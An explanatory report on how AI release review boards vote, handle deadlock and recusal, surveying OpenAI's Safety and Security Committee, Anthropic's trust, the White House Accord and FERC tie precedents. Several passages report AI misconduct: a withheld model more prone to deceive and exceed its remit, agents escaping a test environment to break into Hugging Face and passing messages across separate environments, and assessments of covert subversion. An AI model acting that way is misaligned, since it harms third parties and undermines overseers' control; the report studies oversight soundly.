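# Deadlock rules and conflict-of-interest recusal in external review boards for AI releases

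## What a release review board decides, and the rules that shape its decisions

A release review board is a group outside an AI developer's management that advises on or decides whether the developer may release a model. Such boards take their working rules from much older bodies. They vote, require a minimum attendance, and expect members with a personal stake to step aside. These rules can determine the outcome, since the same opinions from the same members can produce an approval under one way of counting votes and no decision under another.

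### What counts as a release

The boards matter chiefly for frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on the subject, uses the term for highly capable foundation models that could plausibly have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Which models qualify changes over time, because society's defences improve and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Legislators need a more precise threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53 sets it at more than 10^26 computing operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws). A state department must advise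 every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update that definition.

"Release" can mean several different things. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from a fully closed system, through staged, hosted and programming-interface access, to a downloadable model and a fully open one. Most of the cases a review board considers fall into four categories. In internal use, only the developer's own organisation works with the model. With limited access, chosen customers or partners can use it too. With public access, anyone can use the model, but it runs on computers that the developer controls. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

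For a review board, these situations differ in how easily the developer can reverse the release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of users and widening access gradually, since a developer can update or shut down a hosted model with little disruption if a problem appears. Once a developer releases the weights openly, nobody can recall the files, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

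Internal use may be less harmless than it looks. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They argue that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and that some may never be released, because they are most valuable to a developer for automating AI research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reported that developers were increasingly using models this way and that outside oversight remained limited. A board that reviews only the public launch therefore reviews the model only after the developer's staff have started using it.

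California law distinguishes between deploying a model and using it extensively in-house. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation, so lending a model to outside testers does not count. Large developers must also explain how they review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model extensively in-house. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

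The release decision is a practical point for outsiders to intervene because it has a date, somebody at the company has to make it, and it comes before the model reaches outside users. Evidence also becomes public around that time, since the California law requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and of how far outside evaluators took part, no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, counted the release decision among the most important points of intervention for any mechanism meant to reduce AI risk, but noted that some risk bypasses it because people can also misuse published research findings.

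### Five choices in setting up a board

Schuett and colleagues gave the first systematic treatment of how an AI company might build such a body. They found little earlier work beyond a white paper by the consultancy Accenture, which covered a handful of design questions. They write about "ethics boards", meaning any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. This category is broader than release review boards because it includes committees of employees. The paper catalogues options as of April 2023 rather than describing the bodies that can hold back a release today. Its most detailed example, Meta's Oversight Board, rules on Facebook and Instagram posts rather than AI releases.

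Schuett and colleagues sort the design choices into responsibilities, structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Overseeing model releases is one of six possible responsibilities, which also include advising the company's directors and receiving whistleblowers' complaints. A board could oversee releases by writing a general release strategy, examining individual models, or commissioning an outside review. The main structural choice is between an internal board, whose members are employees and which management can disband at will, and an external board, which is a separate legal entity working under a contract. Internal boards get information more easily, but external boards are more independent, which is why Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to agree to one.

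Membership covers how people join and leave the board, how many members it has, what they know, and their hours and pay. The boards surveyed in the paper had between 7 and 22 members. The paper briefly notes that conflicts of interest could have an outsized effect on a smaller board.

Resources means money, information and access to expertise. A board that depends on the company for its facts may get a slanted selection of them. This is one reason to want assessors, which are outside organisations that test models or safeguards and report their findings but do not vote on release. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The organisations are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's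 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the limits on what the assessors may see. Better access would improve their reports but would not make them a board.

A review board's decisions can be binding or advisory. The company must follow a binding decision, because it has committed itself to do so or because the law requires it, but it is free to ignore an advisory one. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. Schuett and colleagues point out that even a board with a contract cannot force the company to comply, because the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach. The contract may also include an override, for instance by letting the company's directors set a decision aside with the same voting majority as the board had. An advisory board can still put pressure on the company by publishing its view, its members can resign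 in public, and employees may threaten to leave. Even so, Schuett and colleagues thought boards with legally binding powers were likely to be more effective and a more credible sign that a company means what it promises.

### Majorities, quorums and deadlock

A vote requires both a quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, and a majority, the number who must agree. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a natural quorum is the number of members who could form a majority, and they warn that a decision made without a quorum may be void.

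Vacant seats do not make a quorum easier to reach. In guidance for the state's public boards, the Oregon Department of Justice explains that the law sets the number and vacancies do not change it. Resignations can therefore leave a board unable to act. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned over the company's plan for taser-carrying drones in schools. If that board had required a quorum of six, the two remaining members could not have decided anything.

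A majority means more than half, but boards can differ on what total they use. A majority of those voting is more than half of the votes cast. An absolute majority is more than half of all seats, whether or not their holders vote. Schuett and colleagues instead use "absolute majority" to mean more than 50% of votes, and they offer two bases for the count. If seven members of a ten-member board attend, a majority is six votes when the base is the whole membership and four when it is the members present. Meta's Oversight Board counts the members present. A board can also require a supermajority, such as two thirds or unanimity, for some or all of its decisions.

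The choice of base changes outcomes. Suppose seven members of that ten-member board are present. Three vote to approve a model, two vote against, and two abstain.

| Rule for approval | Votes needed | Result with three in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting | 3 of 5 | Approved |
| Two thirds of those voting | 4 of 5 | Not approved |
| Majority of members present | 4 of 7 | Not approved |
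| Absolute majority | 6 of 10 | Not approved |

The two abstentions have no effect where the rule counts only votes cast. Where the base is members present or all members, they work like votes against, as Robert's Rules of Order's *frequently asked questions* explain. (Robert's Rules is a widely used American manual of meeting procedure, and its rules give way to any law or bylaw that provides otherwise.)

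In the last three rows, approval failed, but a motion to refuse the release would also have failed, with only two votes in favor. A board's failure to reach any decision is called a deadlock. The best-known cause is a tie, an equal number of votes for and against. A missed supermajority, the lack of a quorum or vacant seats can also cause a deadlock without a tie.

Under Robert's Rules, a tied motion fails. The Oregon lawyers say a tie is not a decision. Both are right, but they leave open whether the developer may release the model, since a failed motion to approve is not obviously an order to hold it back. That depends on the default outcome, which applies if the board reaches no decision. The model stays unreleased if the default is to hold, and the company may go ahead if the default is to release.

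This distinction affects how to read a warning from Schuett and colleagues. If the required majority or the quorum is too high, they write, the board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which could "bias the board towards inaction". Under a release default, though, a board that cannot reach its supermajority allows the release, so inaction need not mean caution. They also warn that a board that can convene only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency. Meta's Oversight Board ordinarily needs eight weeks' notice to meet in person and two days' notice to meet remotely, a difference that would matter a good deal close to a launch date.

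Some boards give the chair a casting vote, an extra or decisive vote that breaks a tie. Robert's Rules do not give the chair a second vote, so a board that wants one needs a rule allowing it. Under Robert's Rules, the chair of a board of up to about a dozen members votes along with everyone else. In a large assembly, the chair usually does not vote but may do so when one vote would change the result, by breaking or creating a tie. Schuett and colleagues' list of voting questions does not cover ties, though it includes details such as paper ballots and the circulation of minutes.

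### Abstention, recusal and disqualification

A conflict of interest is a relationship or interest that could bias a member's judgment, or that a reasonable observer would think could bias it. Under the second condition, a member can have a conflict even if they would have judged fairly.

Abstention means not voting, for any reason, whether or not the member has a conflict of interest. Schuett and colleagues mention people who feel ill-informed, or who mildly disapprove but do not want to block the decision. A member who abstains can still attend the meeting, argue, and count toward the quorum. Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a case because of a conflict of interest, and it loses much of its purpose if the member keeps arguing. Disqualification has the same purpose, but someone else makes the decision and does not need the member's consent.

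Schuett and colleagues write that members with a conflict of interest must abstain, but they do not discuss who decides that a conflict exists. On a board that needs an absolute majority, ordering a member to abstain is in effect ordering them to vote no. Robert's Rules are weaker. Under them, a member with a direct personal or financial interest that the others do not share should not vote, but nobody can compel that member to abstain, so a board that wants the power to disqualify members has to write its own rule.

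Boards have a few ways to limit the effect of losing a member. An alternate, appointed in advance, replaces a member who is absent or recused. A waiver formally permits a member with a known conflict to take part. The rule of necessity is a doctrine that lets a conflicted decision-maker act when withdrawals would otherwise leave nobody able to decide.

### A board of five

Suppose a developer asks an external five-member board to approve a new frontier model for public access. All five seats are filled and every member is available, but one member owns shares in the developer. The board's other rules are not yet set.

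Suppose one member of a five-person review board owns shares in the developer whose model is under review. The board needs a rule for whether any shareholding excludes her or only one large enough to matter to her. She might decide that herself, or the decision could fall to the other four members or someone outside the board, and the developer may have a view as well. If she is excluded, the remaining four can split two against two. Whether she still counts toward the quorum also has to be settled, as does whether her absence makes approval harder or easier than it would have been with her vote. An alternate could take her seat, in which case it matters who picked the alternate. The chair could have a casting vote, but the shareholder might be the chair. If the four remain tied, the board also needs a rule for whether the developer can release the model immediately.

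## Who can hold back an AI release today

Of the bodies that oversee the leading AI developers, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a release. It is also one of the most closely tied to the company it oversees. Its members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and most of the publicly named members also sit on the board of the business. Bodies less closely tied to the developers have less say over releases. The trustees who can replace most of Anthropic's directors have no stated role in launches, and OpenAI's embedded assessors have no vote.

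Management can also hold a model back without any board. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. If the same managers had decided to release the model, the Safety and Security Committee would have been the main check on them.

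### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, management makes the ordinary release decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). These steps come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's committee of directors stands outside management, so it is a release review board in the sense used here, but it is not an external board.

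OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body that spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety procedures and sent recommendations to the full board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced its conversion into a board oversight committee with four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording left unclear whether the four members could stop a release without the other directors.

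The power became more definite in 2025, when OpenAI restructured to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had grounds to review the plan, since OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and holds charitable assets in California. In October 2025 both agreed, with conditions, not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, including the right to appoint and remove its directors.

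The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the committee to remain a committee of the Foundation. It also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In these matters, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

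Delaware's conditions largely match California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee as a critical decision-maker on safety with the power to halt releases. Both states also gave OpenAI a year to ensure that a second Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, does not sit on the company's board.

On paper, the committee's decisions bind the company. It is less clear what happens if the committee reaches no decision. A right to approve releases implies that a release waits until the committee agrees, while a power to halt releases implies that it goes ahead unless the committee acts. The memorandum gives the committee both, and OpenAI has not published the contract that would show how they fit together.

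The advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), which regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, pointed out that OpenAI has disclosed nothing about this contract, including whether it is still in force. The company also has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter, which determines how far the approval right extends. The coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

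The memorandum is enforceable. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But it protects the committee's authority only weakly, because the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing that authority but does not need his permission. The Foundation's control of the company also rests on a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up.

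#### Members and overlapping boards

Kolter still chaired the committee in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join it. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is to recuse himself from OpenAI matters. The announcement did not list the other members, but if all four from 2024 remain, the committee now has five.

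Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board as observers without a vote. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are directors of both the Foundation and the company. On a committee of five, directors of the commercial company would therefore hold three seats, enough for a simple majority.

The overlap is larger on the Foundation's full board. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in mid-2026, including Altman, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said it did this to avoid fragmented governance and to make sure the mission and commercial success advance together. Two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, Christiano's appointment brought the Foundation's board to 11 members, of whom only he and Kolter are not company directors. His appointment met the attorneys general's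 one-year deadline with about six weeks to spare.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She still worried about directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation itself held 26% of the company at the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion, so even a director who serves only the Foundation oversees an institution that gains when the company's value rises.

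The memorandum addresses divided loyalties mainly by making the mission the only consideration in safety decisions. It also requires directors who serve on both boards to receive annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. OpenAI must maintain conflict-of-interest policies, but Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

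#### How the committee has used its power

Soon after the restructuring, Kolter told reporters that the committee could request delays to a release but declined to say whether it ever had (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said that many other times, the committee's requests for information before a final review had delayed the model. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

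This is the best evidence that the committee affects releases, but it is limited. In the testimony that the coalition quotes, Kolter did not give details of the models or the concerns. The company also accepted the requests, so they are not evidence of whether the committee could impose a delay on managers who refused.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage happened during testing inside OpenAI, before any launch review, although the committee's remit covers development as well as deployment. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. As early as May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages across supposedly separate environments but had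 not understood what this meant. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The committee may lack the staff to follow events this closely. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. The committee could get more help under the memorandum, which requires the company to supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

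#### The rules that OpenAI has not published

The 2024 announcement, the memorandum and Delaware's summary of its conditions set no quorum or required majority for the committee and include no tie-breaking rule or recusal procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to comply with California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also lacks these rules. Under its terms, OpenAI presents the committee with material changes to the framework "for oversight" and "may" seek advice from outside experts. The directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for European purposes, but the framework does not specify how they or the committee should vote.

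Such rules, if they exist, are more likely to be in the September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's directors gave the committee its powers. The memorandum quotes one line from this resolution, about overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", but OpenAI has not published the rest. As of September 2026, the company had not revised its older Preparedness Framework for 17 months, and the framework did not yet mention the committee's power to stop a deployment or even the division between the Foundation and the company.

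### Two bodies that OpenAI created with Microsoft

OpenAI once shared some release decisions with Microsoft, which held about 27% of the company after the restructuring. A joint Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, reviewed models before deployment. The board was more independent of OpenAI's management than an internal committee would be, but both companies had a commercial interest in launching the products.

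Two disputes over GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, later became public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of the model in its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. A better voting rule would not have prevented either problem, because the tests in India went ahead before the joint board had reviewed them, and OpenAI's directors had received a wrong account of what the joint board had decided.

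The joint board's membership list and voting rules do not appear to be public, so it is unclear what would have happened if one company's members had wanted to release a model and the other's had not. It is also unclear whether the board still exists. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes extracts from the partnership terms of October 2025 and April 2026. These extracts deal with intellectual property and revenue and do not mention the board.

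The October 2025 terms did briefly provide for another body, an independent panel of experts that would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years, a clause in the partnership meant Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a great deal of money depended on the definition. An earlier agreement reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

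The panel would have settled a commercial question, mainly when Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods ended, and could not have blocked a release. Unlike the other bodies, it had a published default outcome. Microsoft would keep those rights until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. If the panel had split evenly or never met, Microsoft would have kept them through 2030.

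The two companies never published the panel's members or the criteria it would apply. In April 2026 they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. The panel's task appears to have ended with the clause.

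### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Like OpenAI's commercial arm, it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by its activities, and its stated public mission. According to Stokel-Walker, who drew on the prospectus for the share sale, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and can remove the other four. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

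The Trust's four appointees can outvote the founders' three if they agree, but if one of the four has to step aside from a decision, the remaining directors can split three to three. These votes affect a release only if the decision reaches the board, and the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for such decisions to go to the board.

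The Trust's power over a launch is therefore indirect. Trustees who objected to a release could replace directors, and the new directors could then instruct or replace the managers. This might take longer than a launch schedule allows. The Trust's influence also depends heavily on who the trustees are, and Frazier described the choice of five people for the task as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in selecting the initial trustees could help preserve the company's mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

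OpenAI's history suggests that the power to remove people is hard to use. Its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode did not test anyone's power over a release. But it showed that directors could be forced to reverse a decision within a week, even when their legal right to make it was undisputed. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar risk if they tried to influence a launch by changing the board.

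Outside experts have a smaller role. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for severe risks, provides for external review of some of its risk reports. The reviewers comment on Anthropic's reasoning but do not vote on a release. In September, Anthropic also pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

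### Auditors, assessors and government reviewers

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An analysis in the National Law Review sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The named concerns are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
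2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports of the internal and external auditors and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The board committee comes closest to a release review board, since it sits outside management and has some responsibility for the outcome. But the Accord gives it no express power to stop a launch and no instructions for when an auditor finds a serious problem. The Accord also leaves each company to set the committee's procedures, including rules for quorum and ties. The external auditors have no vote. The Accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for them and does not require anyone to publish their reports.

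None of this is legally binding. Trump called the document "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no federal agency supervises compliance. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen propose making one part compulsory by requiring AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety.

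ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its embedded assessors to the Accord. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They can also talk to some of the staff responsible for the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the terms for each organisation, which differ a good deal.

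Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would catch it. They are testing four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

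A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns in conversation with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is looking for misaligned behaviour in a single OpenAI training run. The run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that examining one run was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems is pending agreement on its scope.

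Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire studies how models work internally during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

These assignments hardly cover release decisions. The closest is an eight-week or so follow-on study that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform OpenAI's decisions to release a model. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four organisations is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He welcomed the assessments but concluded that they fell well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access, because they are brief, exclude OpenAI's internal messaging system and limit whom the assessors may speak to.

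Conversations with staff matter more when documents are restricted, and an earlier dispute may make those conversations harder. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026). OpenAI said the researchers had violated policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public facts do not settle who is right, but either way employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell assessors.

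OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for oversight, dispute resolution, conflict disclosure and cool-off periods. On these points, the public knows more about the procedures for people who advise on OpenAI's models than about those for the committee that can block the models' release. How far an assessor can be financially independent of a company it depends on for access is a separate question.

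The US government's review is the furthest removed from the companies. Under the voluntary process associated with Executive Order 14409, officials can examine some of the most advanced models before launch, possibly for up to 30 days. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and called the process productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The White House has not published the framework for these reviews, so the public cannot tell who conducts them, how reviewers settle disagreements, or what they do if they think a model should not be released. Because the process is voluntary, a developer could apparently decline the review and launch anyway.

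| Body | Who sits on it | Power over a release | Public rules on votes and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation; probably five | Can halt a release; also has a contractual approval right | No quorum, majority, tie or recusal rule; conflict policy undisclosed |
| Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | People from both companies | Approved deployments in the GPT-4 period; current status unclear | None known |
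| AGI expert panel, 2025–26 | Never named | None; would have verified a claim of AGI | No voting rule; without a decision, Microsoft kept its research rights through 2030 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five trustees | Indirect, by appointing and removing four of seven directors | Trustees are to have no financial stake |
| Board committees under the White House Accord | Independent directors of each company | No express power | Must be independent; procedures left to each company |
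| External auditors under the Accord | Organisations working with each company | None; they report | No standard of independence |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | None; they report | Protocols on disputes, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods |
| US government pre-release review | Government officials | No known power to block; taking part is voluntary | Framework unpublished |

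## Deadlock: what happens to the release when the board cannot decide

OpenAI has not published what happens to a model when its Safety and Security Committee reaches no decision. Older institutions have written rules for deadlock, and those rules differ. A company's proposal can take effect if the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission splits evenly over it, but a study cannot begin if an American research ethics board's vote is tied.

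### Four ways to reach no decision

A board can fail to reach a decision because of a tie, a missed supermajority, a lack of quorum or vacant seats. On the five-member board described earlier, with a quorum of three, the vote ties if the member who owns shares steps aside and the other four split evenly. If the rules require four votes either to approve or to refuse, a vote of three to two also leaves the matter open. If only two members attend, they cannot hold a valid vote. One vacant seat makes a tie possible, and three make a quorum impossible until someone fills at least one of them.

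In every case the default outcome decides whether the developer may release the model.

The causes of deadlock differ in what they reveal about the model. After a two–two tie, the developer knows that two people who studied the evidence opposed the release. A three–two vote that misses a supermajority may mean that most of the board favoured it. The lack of a quorum is no evidence either way, because the board has not judged the model.

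An absent member may be back the following week, but a vacancy lasts until someone makes an appointment. If the developer makes the appointments, and the release goes ahead by default when the board cannot decide, the developer has a reason to leave seats empty.

### How the wording of the question sets the default

Suppose the four remaining members vote on whether to approve the release and split two to two. The motion fails, and the model stays unreleased. If the chair had instead asked them to vote on whether to block the release, they would have split the same way. That motion would also have failed, and the developer could have released the model.

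A drafter could also set a charter's deadlock default without thinking about ties. A right to approve releases implies that a tied vote holds the release, while a power to halt them implies that the release goes ahead, as with the two powers of OpenAI's committee.

US energy law uses both forms for the same kind of decision, as the federal appeals court ruling in *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Third Circuit, 2023) explains. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility can change its own rates on 60 days' notice, and the regulator then checks whether the new rates are "just and reasonable". Under section 206, the regulator can change a rate itself, but only after finding the existing one unjust and unreasonable. A tied commission cannot make that finding, so the old rate stays. The same 2–2 split could therefore let a new rate take effect or leave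 the old one in place, depending on who started the proceeding.

The simplest protection is a separate sentence in the charter that sets what happens to the release if the board has not decided by a given date, so that the wording of a motion cannot change the result.

### A proposal that took effect on a tied vote

The regulator in that case, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), has five seats and a quorum of three, and it needs a majority of the members present to act. In the summer of 2021 one seat was empty. On 30 July PJM Interconnection, which manages the electricity grid for about 50 million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, filed a change to its capacity market, an auction that pays power producers for promising to have electricity available three years later.

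The dispute was about a minimum price for bids. In 2019 FERC had voted two to one to make PJM apply the minimum to power plants with state subsidies, so that the subsidies could not push auction prices down. PJM now wanted to narrow the rule. It argued that consumers in states with subsidies were paying twice, once for the plants their states supported and again for the plants that won the auction.

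The commissioners split two to two. The 60 days ran out on 28 September, and the next day FERC's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021) confirmed that PJM's change had taken effect because the commissioners disagreed about whether it was lawful.

A hold default would not have been neutral either, because blocking PJM's filing would have kept in force a 2019 rule that most of the commission wanted to change. S&P Global (2021) reported that three of the four commissioners agreed that PJM had to abandon the rule. One of the three, Mark Christie, wrote in a statement published by FERC that it needed to be replaced or significantly modified. He still opposed PJM's replacement and would have preferred to reject it and open an investigation into a better one.

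Two weeks later, the same default helped the other side. FERC split again over a plan for trading electricity across the Southeast, and the plan took effect on 12 October. Supporters expected savings of up to $150 million a year, while opponents thought the protections against market manipulation were inadequate, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Commissioners Each Explain Southeast Energy Market Exchange Impasse* (2021). The opponents, chairman Richard Glick and Allison Clements, had both supported PJM's change. FERC's default favours whoever files a proposal, regardless of which commissioners support it.

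#### Written reasons and court review

In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it could not review a rate change that took effect when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission deadlocked, because a deadlock was not an order. The judges said any unfairness was for Congress to remedy, and in 2018 Congress amended the law so that such a deadlock counts as an order accepting the change, which opponents can appeal. Each commissioner must also put a written explanation on the record. The amendment covers two–two splits caused by "vacancy, incapacity, or recusal", as well as the lack of a quorum.

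Glick and Clements explained their support for PJM's change in a joint statement of 86 pages. The two opponents wrote separately. Danly (2021), in *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, called the change unjust and unreasonable, but he issued the statement four weeks after the change had taken effect. Reasons given that late can still help a court, but not anyone deciding whether to go ahead. If a review board's rules allow a release to proceed when the board cannot decide, the board would need to collect its members' reasons before that default applied.

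Opponents also asked FERC to reconsider. FERC issued no order, which counted as a refusal, according to its summary of the litigation. Its earlier failure to act on PJM's proposal had counted as approval.

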